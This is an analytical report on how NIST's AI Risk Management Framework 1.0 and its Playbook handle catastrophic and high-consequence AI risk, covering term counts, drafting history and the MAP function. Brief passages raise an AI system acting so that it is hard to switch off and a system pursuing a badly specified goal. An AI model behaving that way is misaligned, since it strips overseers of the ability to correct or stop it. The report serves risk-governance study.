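# How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 treats catastrophic and high-consequence risk

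## What the AI RMF and its Playbook are

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, is numbered NIST AI 100-1 and is a little over forty pages long. An online companion, the Playbook, contains suggestions for putting the framework into practice. Organisations that build, buy or run AI systems can use the two together to find out what harm a system could do, judge how serious that harm is and decide how to respond.

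NIST wrote the framework for AI systems of every kind, so a bank with a credit-scoring model and a laboratory training the world's most capable systems use the same document. It has no chapter on extreme harm, meaning harm of very large magnitude whose probability is low or unknown (the term is not NIST's). Any help it offers with such harm therefore has to come mostly from its general definitions and outcomes.

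### Who wrote it, and for whom

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a larger defence law, directed NIST to develop the framework and specified that it be voluntary. NIST spent 18 months on the text, issuing a formal request for information, holding three workshops and taking public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed. A text that so many parties have to accept tends to be worded generally, and this one is general throughout. NIST suggests citing it as Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, so some of the literature refers to the framework as Tabassi.

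NIST wrote the AI RMF for "AI actors", a term it borrows from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for people and organisations that play an active part in the life of an AI system. The primary audience is those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or use AI systems, or who manage that work. A second audience informs the first and is made up of trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, advocacy groups, end users and communities that a system might affect. NIST gives this second group important tasks, including to "designate boundaries for AI operation", but the framework is voluntary and does not oblige developers to respect those boundaries. This matters more as the possible harm grows, because most of the people whom an extreme harm would reach belong to the second audience or to neither.

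NIST does not license AI systems or fine anyone for ignoring its advice. Some laws refer to the framework, but the legal force comes from those laws. NIST warns that using the framework alone will not produce the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs. Those depend on commitment from an organisation's senior managers.

### How the document works

Part 1 has four prose chapters, which explain what NIST means by risk and why AI risk is hard to measure, who the framework is for, what makes an AI system trustworthy, and what benefits the framework's users can expect. The chapter on trustworthiness covers validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness.

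Part 2 contains the Core, which is the working part, and a short chapter on profiles. The Core sorts the work into four functions:

| Function | What its outcomes concern | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Policies, roles, accountability and culture across the organisation | 19 |
| MAP | The context in which a system operates, and the risks that arise there | 18 |
| MEASURE | Assessing, analysing and tracking those risks | 22 |
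| MANAGE | Ranking the risks and acting on them | 13 |

The GOVERN function applies at all stages of an organisation's risk management. An organisation can apply MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE to a particular system at a particular stage of its life cycle. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories. For example, MAP 5.1 is the first subcategory of the fifth category under MAP.

Each subcategory describes an outcome, meaning a condition that holds once the organisation has done the work. NIST mostly leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve the outcome, what evidence to collect and what counts as passing. On trustworthiness, for example, it leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. People call the framework outcome-based for this reason. A small clinic and a large software company can use the same document, but two organisations can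 also claim the same outcome after very different amounts of work.

The Playbook supplies some of the method missing from the AI RMF by suggesting actions for achieving the outcome in each subcategory. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, and tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit their use case or interests.

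GOVERN 1.6 is a simple example of how the two fit together. The outcome in the Core is that an organisation has mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems, and gives those mechanisms resources in line with its risk priorities. How to build an inventory, or what belongs in it, the Core leaves open. The Playbook entry opens with an explanation of what an inventory is and why it helps, for instance when someone has to find out quickly which models are in use. The suggested actions come next:

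- Write policies for creating and maintaining the inventory.
- Make a specific person or team responsible for it.
- Decide which systems go in. NIST prefers all of them, and suggests high-risk systems or those in high-stakes settings as the minimum.
- Decide what to record about each one, such as its documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and the people to contact.

A clinic with three purchased tools could do all this in a spreadsheet, while a large developer would need a database and staff to run it. An organisation that follows none of the suggestions can still reach the outcome in its own way. It is easy to work out what actions an inventory requires, and an outsider could check the result in an afternoon. This is harder when the outcome depends on someone's estimate of how likely or how bad an event would be, as most of the outcomes that bear on extreme harm do.

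Playbook entries attach to subcategories, which exist only in Part 2 of the framework, so no sentence in Part 1 has its own entry. That includes the framework's most direct sentence on catastrophic risk, the stopping provision in section 1.2.3. A team that works only from the Core tables and the Playbook may never read that provision in its original place.

### The terms that carry the weight

NIST defines **risk** as "the composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. It adapted this definition from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. For harms, NIST adds that risk is a function of how great the harm would be and how likely it is, but it does not specify the function.

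The obvious way to combine the probability and magnitude of a harm is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of injuring ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a million both come to one expected injury, so multiplication ranks them as equal. Many people would not, and NIST's wording leaves an organisation free to give the larger harm more weight. Rating a risk is harder when nobody can estimate the probability, because any function of the two then lacks an input. NIST cautions that failure to measure a risk properly does not mean that the risk is either high or low. This rules out treating an unknown risk as small, but does not provide a way to rate it.

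**Risk tolerance** is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level. Organisations should follow any level set by laws or sector rules. Where none is set, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

**Residual risk** is what remains after an organisation has treated a risk. Suppose a company finds that its customer-service chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and treats the risk by adding a filter. The dangerous answers that still get through are the residual risk, and the company's risk tolerance determines whether it accepts them. NIST wants providers to document residual risk so that they fully consider the dangers of releasing the product and end users know about them.

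The last two definitions are in tension, and NIST does not resolve it. The organisation sets the tolerance, but NIST says residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". A customer using the chatbot can at least read the warning and go elsewhere, but people outside the company have no such choice when a harm spreads well beyond its customers.

A **go/no-go decision** is the decision whether to go ahead with designing, developing or deploying a system. NIST expects an organisation to learn enough about context and impacts through MAP to make an initial one.

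**TEVV** stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification roughly means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST wants TEVV done throughout a system's life so that an organisation can correct problems midway, manage them afterwards and track risks that emerge late. NIST considers it best practice for the people who verify and validate a model to be separate from those who build and use it.

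A **profile** adapts the functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST published a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in July 2024. According to its main framework page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

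### Where the revision stands

NIST calls the framework a living document, and version 1.0 includes a plan for revising it. A minor revision would produce version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0. A version control table is to list every change with its date. NIST expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

The White House called for a revision ahead of that timetable. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is a programme for removing regulatory barriers and promoting investment in AI. According to a NIST notice above the online *Executive Summary* of the framework, the plan tasked the agency with revising version 1.0 to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, a list that does not include catastrophic risk.

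Even so, the edits could affect passages that matter for extreme harm. Version 1.0 recommends "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams", partly for safety, because a broader range of perspectives can help them find problems and identify emergent risks. An editor could delete only the reference to demographic diversity, or could cut the whole passage, including its reasoning. Cutting the whole passage would remove some of the little that Part 1 says about how to notice a danger nobody has seen before.

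The best public hint about the scale of the revision is an industry letter. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials. The letter said the department was preparing "targeted modifications" and urged it to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. "Targeted" is the associations' description, and they have an interest in the outcome because, by their account, companies have invested heavily in implementing the framework. If they are right, the four functions will survive, and the stopping provision probably will too. But the Action Plan's list does not limit what else NIST may change.

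No revised text or public draft of the framework had been found by 4 December 2026. NIST stated on its main page in June that version 1.0 "is being revised", and on its resource site in August that a revised version was in progress. It plans to update the Playbook after the framework. The only April 2026 item on NIST's main page is a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which does not change the framework, although at least one vendor's blog has claimed that a "2.0 draft" appeared that month.

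The next edition may have a different name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST has already retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, the date of the original page), though at the end of September 2026 the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under that name. Anyone looking for a successor should therefore check the version number and change table as well as the title. Until one appears, the January 2023 text remains current.

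## What the text says about catastrophic and society-wide harm

The word "catastrophic" occurs once in version 1.0 of the framework, in section 1.2.3, which gives the presence of catastrophic risk as one of three examples of situations in which work on an AI system should stop. The framework otherwise addresses extreme harm only through remarks on how far a harm can spread, how severely it can hurt people and how hard it is to foresee. Most of these remarks are one sentence long, and they are scattered from the Executive Summary to the appendices.

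Version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web copy of the framework's first chapter, carried the stopping provision unchanged that August, but it numbers the section 1.1.3 instead of 1.2.3.

### A count of the words

The table below shows how often ten terms appear in the framework and in Playbook entries from NIST's *Govern*, *Map* and *Manage*. The framework counts cover the whole document, including captions and appendices, but not text inside figures. The Playbook counts leave out the titles of works that NIST cites. All counts exclude related forms such as "severity" and "societal".

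| Term | Framework 1.0 | Playbook, GOVERN 1 to 5 | Playbook, MAP | Playbook, MANAGE 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| severe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| serious | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| critical | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| irreversible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| society | 22 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| planet | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| low-probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| emergent | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

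Some of these counts are misleading. The framework uses "critical" three times, in "critical thinking", in a remark about measurements that lack "critical nuance", and in "other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy", and none of these uses concerns extreme harm. National security is mentioned once, in the name of a commission. "Society" appears 22 times, but four of those uses are in the phrase "civil society" or the title of a book, and only about a third are in lists of those whom AI can harm or affect.

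The Playbook fills two of the gaps. Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST describes a risk scale whose top level covers "irredeemable" losses, the closest these entries come to "irreversible". The losses can be human, environmental, financial, or reputational, so a company's own ruin qualifies. Under MAP 5.2, NIST adds national security to the things an AI system can damage.

The word "catastrophic" appears in the Playbook as part of a citation. The cited work is *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, a 2022 paper by Anthony Barrett and three colleagues, and its subtitle refers to standards for catastrophic AI risks. NIST lists the paper in the references for GOVERN 4.2, MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 2.2 but does not summarise it in any of them.

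### The passages that bear on extreme harm

Counting words misses passages that address very large or unforeseeable harm in milder language. The next table lists the framework's passages that help a user deal with either kind of harm, in the order they appear. "Description" marks passages where NIST states or defines something, "advice" marks its recommendations, and "outcome" marks the Core's numbered results.

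| Place | Substance | Key words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Summary | AI can harm anyone from one person to the planet, and its risks differ in duration, probability, spread and impact | "high- or low-probability", "high- or low-impact" | Description |
| Executive Summary, box | Sustainability means meeting present needs without cost to those who come later | "future generations" | Description |
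| 1.1 | Society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm | "magnitude of harm" | Description |
| 1.1, Figure 1 | Examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | "ecosystems" | Description |
| 1.2.1 | Failure to measure a risk does not make the risk high or low | "inability to appropriately measure" | Description |
| 1.2.1 | Organisations gain by tracking emergent risks and considering ways to measure them | "emergent risks" | Advice |
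| 1.2.1 | Some risks lie hidden and grow as a system changes | "latent" | Description |
| 1.2.3 | The highest risks call for the most urgent and thorough treatment | "most urgent prioritization" | Advice |
| 1.2.3 | Stopping provision | "severe harms", "catastrophic risks" | Advice |
| 1.2.3 | Systems that deal only with other computers may start with lower priority, but can still affect safety | "downstream safety or social implications" | Advice |
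| 3.1 | Some failures do more harm than others, and organisations should put reducing harm first | "greater harm" | Advice |
| 3.2 | A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | "human life" | Description |
| 3.2 | Possible serious injury or death calls for the most urgent and thorough treatment | "serious injury or death" | Advice |
| 3.4 | When consequences are severe, developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability | "life and liberty" | Advice |
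| 5.1 | Governance includes managing risks to users and to others | "across society" | Description |
| GOVERN 4.1 | Policies foster a safety-first mindset | "safety-first" | Outcome |
| GOVERN 6.2 | Plans exist for failures in high-risk systems or data from outside suppliers | "high-risk" | Outcome |
| MAP 1.1 | The organisation understands and documents possible impacts, up to the planet | "society, and the planet" | Outcome |
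| MAP 5.1 | The organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | "likelihood and magnitude" | Outcome |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Measurement starts with the most significant risks, and the organisation documents what it cannot measure | "most significant" | Outcome |
| MEASURE 2.6 | The organisation shows that the system is safe and can fail safely | "fail safely" | Outcome |
| MEASURE 3.1 and 3.2 | The organisation tracks unanticipated risks and considers how to track those that are hard to assess | "unanticipated, and emergent" | Outcome |
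| MANAGE 1.2 and 1.3 | The organisation ranks risks and plans responses to the high-priority ones | "high priority" | Outcome |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Staff follow procedures when a previously unknown risk comes to light | "previously unknown risk" | Outcome |
| Appendix B | Risks can exceed one enterprise and affect society | "bigger than an enterprise" | Description |
| Appendix B | Failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict | "emergent properties" | Description |
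| Appendix B | AI can have side effects that statistical measures do not reveal | "side effects" | Description |

NIST mentions low probability only once, in the Executive Summary, where it describes how AI risks vary. They can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. A reader can combine "low-probability" with "high-impact" to arrive at extreme risk, but NIST does not single out that combination or suggest that it needs separate handling.

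Figure 1 groups examples of harm under three headings: people, organisations and ecosystems. The ecosystem heading covers damage to natural resources and the planet, as well as to the global financial system, supply chains and other interdependent systems. This is the closest Part 1 comes to describing a society-wide disaster, since a collapse of payments or food distribution would fit here. The chart does not use the word "catastrophic" or indicate the size of the harms, so a brief disruption to one supplier falls under the same heading as the failure of a whole supply chain.

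NIST is firmer in section 3.2, where it asks for "the most urgent prioritization and most thorough risk management process" wherever a safety risk could cause serious injury or death. Section 1.2.3 uses the same phrase for an organisation's highest risks. This is useful because a team following the framework cannot treat a possibly fatal fault as minor. But a fault in a driver-assistance system that might kill one motorist already qualifies for the most thorough treatment NIST describes, so there is no higher level for a fault that might kill thousands. NIST says that safety risks may need different approaches depending on their severity, but not how the approach should change.

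Section 3.4, on transparency, says that when consequences are severe, "such as when life and liberty are at stake", developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion. "Should consider" is weak wording for a case in which people may die. More openness would help outsiders examine a dangerous system and establish who is responsible for it, but it does not by itself make the harm less likely.

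Appendix B describes how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. NIST treats the possible scale of harm as common to both, writing that, "As with traditional software", AI risks can be "bigger than an enterprise, span organizations, and lead to societal impacts". The appendix presents the difficulty of foreseeing harm as new, or at least worse, with AI. Its list of differences includes trouble predicting how the "emergent properties" of large pre-trained models will fail, and an inability to detect side effects beyond what statistical measures can pick up. Pre-trained models are trained once on a great deal of data and then adapted by others, and their emergent properties are ones that nobody designed.

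The framework's design is mismatched to society-wide harm because it relies on individual organisations to manage it. NIST takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, where it means activities "to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". If a harm is larger than any one organisation, the organisation managing it will suffer only part of the damage and may see only part of the danger. NIST recognises both the size of such harms and each participant's limited view. Voluntary guidance could hardly have given the work to anyone else, but a company that follows the text closely could manage its own exposure well and leave the wider risk much as it was.

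### Strong words in Part 1, neutral outcomes in the Core

The words "catastrophic", "severe" and "serious" appear a total of four times in the framework, all in Part 1. Two are in the stopping provision, one is in section 3.2 and one is in section 3.4. None of these words appears in the Core's 72 subcategories, so a checklist copied from the Core's tables will omit them.

The subcategories allow for differences in risk. Several call for organisations to match their effort to their own priorities or risk tolerance, and three refer to some higher category: "high-risk" in GOVERN 6.2, "most significant" in MEASURE 1.1 and "high priority" in MANAGE 1.3. But NIST doesn't define any of these terms by how much harm is possible. A small retailer's most significant AI risk might be a pricing error, while an advanced model developer's might threaten people in other countries, yet both can report the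 same outcome in the same words.

Neutral wording makes sense because most of the organisations NIST had in mind will never run a system that could cause a disaster, so most would leave an outcome about extreme harm blank. The likelihood and magnitude ratings covered by MAP 5.1 are enough in principle to separate an extreme risk from an ordinary one, but only if someone inside the organisation has thought of the extreme harm and rated it as such. An explicit question about whether the system could cause a catastrophe would at least oblige a team that saw no such risk to write that down.

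The Playbook offers some prompts for considering society-wide harm. Under MAP 2.3, NIST suggests checking a system for capabilities its makers did not plan and revisiting earlier risk work if any turn up. Under MAP 2.2, it suggests recording the system's connections to outside networks, financial markets and critical infrastructure, along with the harm that might result from them. Both unplanned capabilities and outside connections could cause harm to spread far beyond the people who use a system.

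Elsewhere the Playbook, like the Core, does little to distinguish more serious risks from less serious ones. Under MANAGE 1.3, NIST suggests giving priority to risks involving "physical safety, legal liabilities, regulatory compliance", along with negative impacts on individuals, groups or society. By this guidance, a threat to people's lives and a threat of litigation both deserve priority. Under MANAGE 2.1, NIST does suggest working out how to allocate resources for systems "with high uncertainty or where risk management is insufficient". That suits extreme risk better than ranking by estimated probability would, but it concerns budgets and staff and doesn't say how to use them.

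Section 1.2.3 could also mislead readers who use it to set priorities. NIST suggests that systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data may start with lower priority than those that deal directly with people. This reasoning suits privacy and discrimination but is a poor fit for extreme harm, because software that balances an electricity grid from sensor readings could fall into the lower-priority group. NIST corrects for this later in the same paragraph, adding that such systems can have downstream effects on safety and need regular assessment.

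### The harms NIST does not name

Neither the framework nor the Playbook entries counted above contain the phrase "loss of control" or the words "biological", "weapon" or "extinction".

For some of these harms, the framework includes a safeguard but does not describe the harm. Section 3.2 includes "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention" in systems that depart from what their makers expect. Anyone worried about losing control of an AI system would want that ability, but the paragraph is about malfunction in general. A team could meet the description by providing an off switch for a faulty scheduling tool. NIST does not raise the possibility that a system might act in ways that make it hard to switch off.

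The framework is less explicit about weapons. The common security concerns in section 3.3 are attacks on AI systems: inputs crafted to fool a model, tampering with its training data, and theft of the model. The framework covers help that a model might give an attacker only in a parenthesis about "abuse or misuse" and in an Appendix B reference to security abuses that AI enables. These phrases are broad enough to include whether a laboratory's model could help somebody make a pathogen, but that question is not in the framework.

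The framework is a general document, but it does name particular dangers. Infringement of intellectual property appears in two subcategories, GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.1. Privacy, bias and environmental impact each have a subcategory under MEASURE, and bias also takes up most of a section in Part 1. An organisation that works through the Core will therefore find a prompt about copyright but none about mass casualties. Generality alone does not explain this selection. NIST more likely concentrated on harms that already had a body of law, research or complaints behind them, as tends to happen in documents built on consensus.

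### How the wording changed before publication

NIST said more about extreme harm early in the framework's development than in the final version. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, an eight-page outline dated 13 December 2021, invited comments on the agency's approach. On its first page of argument, the paper gives effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as its example of what makes AI risks unusually hard to manage. The next sentence discusses scenarios that could bring "catastrophic risks to society" and recommends attention to two matters.

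One of the risks the concept paper mentions, without explaining the term, is the aggregate risk from effects with low probability and high consequence. Suppose that a hundred separate systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster that year is nearly one in ten. Each operator, looking only at its own system, would see a remote possibility. Version 1.0 has no outcome that would lead anyone to combine these chances across organisations.

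The other matter is "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means that a system pursues the goals people intend it to. Version 1.0 has no corresponding clause, and NIST writes there instead about aligning people's decisions, guidelines and practices with their aims.

The final Executive Summary keeps all four adjectives from the earlier document's opening example but pairs each with its opposite. The passage described one especially troublesome kind of risk, and it now lists ways in which risks vary.

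The final text also gained a link between catastrophe and stopping work, which the stopping provision makes in a single clause. The concept paper mentioned catastrophe without saying that anyone should stop work because of it, and mentioned stopping separately, as one decision that an analysis of benefits, costs and risks might support. The clause is arguably more useful than a paragraph of concern, although users no longer have that paragraph to help them recognise a catastrophic risk. NIST also expanded the list of those who can suffer harm from individuals, groups, organisations and society in 2021 to include communities, the environment and the planet by 2023.

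NIST issued two drafts for comment between the concept paper and version 1.0, in March and August 2022. Comparing the two documents therefore shows only the net change, and any of these changes could have been made in either draft or in the final editing.

A quieter change affects which risks stay in the process from start to finish:

| Step | Concept paper, December 2021 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
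|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Risks are "enumerated" | Each "identified impact" receives a likelihood and a magnitude (MAP 5.1) |
| Measuring them | Enumerated risks, "where possible" | Enumerated risks, "starting with the most significant" (MEASURE 1.1) |
| Ranking them | By "measured severity" | By impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods (MANAGE 1.2) |
| Responding | Enumerated risks | Risks "deemed high priority" (MANAGE 1.3) |

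In the concept paper, every risk on the list went forward to be managed, even if the decision was only to accept it. NIST also wanted a process for adding risks that the first list had missed. The 2023 framework filters the listed risks twice, once before measurement and again before response, and an extreme harm of unknown probability can drop out at either stage. A risk has to be judged significant to be measured first, and it has to be judged high priority before MANAGE 1.3 calls for a planned response.

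The older wording was no guarantee either. "Where possible" would have let an organisation avoid measuring anything difficult, and ranking risks by measured severity would have favoured harms with available data. Version 1.0 makes up for some of what was lost. MEASURE 1.1 calls for organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and MEASURE 3.1 keeps the idea of looking out for risks nobody had listed. Some filtering is unavoidable, since no organisation can plan a full response to every risk it can imagine. But the filters have no exception for harms so large that they should stay in consideration even when the estimate is poor.

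The framework ranks risks for treatment by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The concept paper's formula did not include available resources or methods. Good methods often do not exist for extreme risks, and the framework's formula, read literally, lets that count against treating them. NIST's Playbook page for the same outcome has "or" in place of "and", which may be a copying slip. Read literally, that version would allow an organisation to rank its risks by available resources or methods alone.

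NIST made two other notable changes between the concept paper and version 1.0. It removed the Implementation Tiers, which were for judging whether an organisation's processes and resources were sufficient for the risks it faced. It also added "pro-innovation" to its list of attributes that the framework should have, although it states in Appendix D of version 1.0 that the attributes "have remained intact" since work began. NIST had already written in 2021 of leaving flexibility for innovation, so the addition is more a shift of emphasis than a reversal. Neither document connects it with the passages on catastrophe.

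Misinformation and climate change are among the subjects the White House told NIST to remove, but version 1.0 never mentions either by name. The next revision may be hard to predict, because an editor would have to decide whether the instructions also cover related terms, most obviously the references to the environment and the planet. MAP 1.1 is the only numbered outcome that mentions the planet, so a small cut there would remove the widest scale of harm from the Core.

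## Identifying and rating an extreme harm with the MAP function

NIST expects most users to set up their policies under GOVERN before moving to MAP. Users identify extreme harms mainly under MAP 1.1, then rate them under MAP 5.1. Both subcategories and their Playbook entries belong to version 1.0, which was still current in early December 2026.

### Starting from what a system is for

Under MAP 1.1, a team documents the system's purpose, its potential benefits, the laws and norms that apply and where people will use it. The team also considers who the users are, what they expect, the assumptions behind the design and whom the system could affect, from one person to the planet. The team draws its list of harms from this description. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading chest scans can identify most of the harms worth recording by naming the staff who will use it, the patients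 it will affect and the result of a missed tumour.

In the Playbook, NIST warns organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and perhaps misuse widely deployed AI tools, whatever the makers intended. It suggests considering unanticipated purposes with human factors specialists, and analysing the time frame, geography and physical surroundings of the system's use. Under MAP 2.2, it adds that teams should document the conditions that fall outside the intended use. The most useful prompts are under MAP 3.2, where NIST suggests asking who or what could be harmed, when and how. It suggests putting these questions to people outside the development team when the harms are not obvious.

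A team could identify an extreme harm this way, but nothing prompts it to. In the same MAP 3.2 entry, NIST describes negative impacts as ranging from minor annoyance to serious injury, financial losses and regulatory enforcement, and a team guided by this range would stop well short of a regional disaster. A team can list all the harms of the few intended uses, but not those of every other use. NIST offers little help in choosing which other uses to examine, beyond suggesting a close look at unplanned uses in settings the organisation already considers high-risk.

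### Models with no fixed setting

MAP 1.1 is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The developer can describe its purpose only in broad terms, such as answering questions and writing software, and cannot list the settings where it will be used, because customers choose them after release. NIST recognises part of the problem, noting that developers often do not know how people may use a system, and that a company deploying someone else's pre-trained model may not realise that its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind.

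NIST writes in the Playbook entry for MAP 3.3 that large language models and open-ended chatbots on the public internet have many risks that are hard to map, measure and manage, because both the task and the surroundings vary. It recommends a narrower scope, such as a chatbot that gives templated answers along a set path. A bank can follow this advice when it puts a chatbot on its website, but the company that sells the underlying model cannot, because it is selling a model meant for many uses.

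Under MAP 4.2, NIST also suggests treating a third party that obstructs risk mapping as a sign of increased risk, so a bank that cannot find out what its supplier has tested has a reason to be more careful. NIST gives the supplier less guidance. It suggests that the supplier record whether other AI systems depend on its system and consider how other applications could use its features, but each suggestion is a single line in a long entry.

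For a general-purpose model, it is better to start from its capabilities than from its purpose. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in the software that controls power stations without knowing who would ask it to. NIST's suggestion under MAP 2.3 to check for unplanned capabilities supports this approach, but it appears in an entry mostly about data and experimental design and does not name any capability to check for.

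### Looking for misuse and for warning signs

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which NIST cites under MAP 5.1, addresses both the open-ended search and the missing setting. It contains draft guidance that NIST could have adopted for version 1.0. The four researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, thought NIST had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. They revised the paper in February 2023, a month after the framework came out, and identify the parts to use for MAP 1.1 and MAP 5.1.

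Their search for unintended uses goes roughly as follows:

- List other uses that customers might attempt, including beneficial ones.
- Look for misuse cases through threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how, or red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Accidental misuse counts as well as malicious misuse.
- Record whether each misuse case involves an attack on the AI system or the use of the system to attack something else.
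- Repeat the search at every major stage of the system's life, and come back to it at planned milestones or at least once a year.

The framework's security section mostly covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them, so a developer following Barrett and colleagues would have to record separately that somebody could use its model against a power grid. Barrett and colleagues want security staff involved in the search for harms, along with people from product development, operations, policy and ethics, and suggest including researchers who know what the system can do.

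They also advise teams to look for scenarios with high consequences for society, rather than concentrating only on the most likely ones. Teams should not ignore novel or extreme events, or scenarios whose probability or magnitude nobody can measure yet, especially if the result could be catastrophic. The framework's own filters lack this instruction, and they let a poorly understood risk drop out because nobody has judged it significant. A team should also look beyond the next year and decide in advance which events would make it reassess, such as the failure of a safeguard or the early arrival of much more powerful AI.

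For a general-purpose model, the most useful part of the paper is a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

- Systems could fail together across several high-stakes areas, such as critical infrastructure and essential services. Many products built on one model can share its weaknesses.
- Smaller effects could accumulate, or occur together, until they are serious for society as a whole. One example is a bias that affects a large share of the population in the same way.
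- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, as a cutting-edge language model does, or could speed up the improvement of the most advanced AI systems, for instance by writing their code.
- The system could do great harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, such as a short-term measure that stands in for what people want in the long run.

These factors describe the system rather than an event, so a team can check them before it has thought of any particular disaster. That makes the list useful when the setting is missing. The list can separate general-purpose models from a warehouse scheduling tool, but it will not do much to separate one general-purpose model from another. Almost any large language model has high-impact uses beyond the intended one, and the researchers' examples of cutting-edge general-purpose systems include BERT, a Google language model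 from 2018 that few people would now consider dangerous.

### What counts as evidence

Under MAP 5.1, a team estimates how likely each identified harm is and how large it would be. NIST names five sources of evidence: expected use, past uses of AI systems in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system, and "other data". These sources are sensible for ordinary harms. A company assessing a customer-service chatbot, for example, can look at what similar chatbots have done, read complaints and make a fair estimate of how often its own will give bad advice.

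A team can learn little about harm from unexpected use by studying expected use. Past uses and incident reports also contain no record of a disaster that has never happened. Even if a system had a 26 per cent chance of disaster each year, it would still run for ten years without one about one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance is below 1 in 10,000, an assessor would need nearly 30,000 system-years without a disaster. The record can still help if it includes near misses or failed attempts to cause a disaster.

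Feedback from outsiders is more promising if the team chooses people who know something about the harm. Users can report a chatbot's bad advice, but they are unlikely to know what a coordinated attack on substations would do, whereas grid operators would know. Under MAP 5.2, NIST suggests having a team independent of design and development assess the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, which would also reduce the temptation for developers to underrate their own product's risks.

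Ratings of extreme harm must therefore rely mostly on "other data", which NIST does not define. Red teaming, which NIST suggests under MAP 5.1, could count, as could simulations and expert judgment. A red team can show that a model is able to help with an attack, and a simulation of the grid can show how far the damage would spread. Neither shows how often someone will attempt an attack, so an estimate of the likelihood of harm that depends on an attacker includes a guess about human intentions.

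MAP 5.1 also doesn't specify which likelihood to estimate. For an attack that damages a grid, an assessor could rate the chance of an attack that involves the model, or only the chance that the model adds. The two can differ a great deal, because an attacker might succeed without AI. Both are defensible, since the first measures the danger people face and the second measures what the developer could change. A team should write down which one it has estimated, because readers can't tell from the rating alone.

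### From estimates to a score

Under GOVERN 1.3 of the Playbook, NIST describes the typical approach as multiplying the impact and likelihood estimates, or combining them qualitatively, to produce a risk score, and gives the formula "risk ≈ impact x likelihood". The organisation then places the score on a risk scale. The scale may be as simple as red, amber and green, or may use simulations or econometric methods, which estimate effects statistically from economic data. Under MAP 5.1, NIST suggests the same kinds of scale for rating impact alone, and recommends applying one scale uniformly to all of an organisation's AI systems.

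A three-colour scale does little to distinguish among the most severe risks. If a company marks in red every system that could kill someone, a delivery robot and a model that could help black out a region get the same rating. Using one scale for all products lets managers compare them, but if they set the bands so that their ordinary products spread across all three colours, any system that could cause extreme harm gets the same rating as the worst of the ordinary ones.

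The formula also covers two different calculations. When likelihood is a probability per year and impact is a number of deaths, the product is the expected number of deaths per year, which an assessor can compare across systems. When the inputs are ranks, such as 1 for "rare" and 5 for "almost certain", the product has no unit. Multiplying ranks treats them as amounts, even though the difference between 1 and 2 need not equal the difference between 4 and 5.

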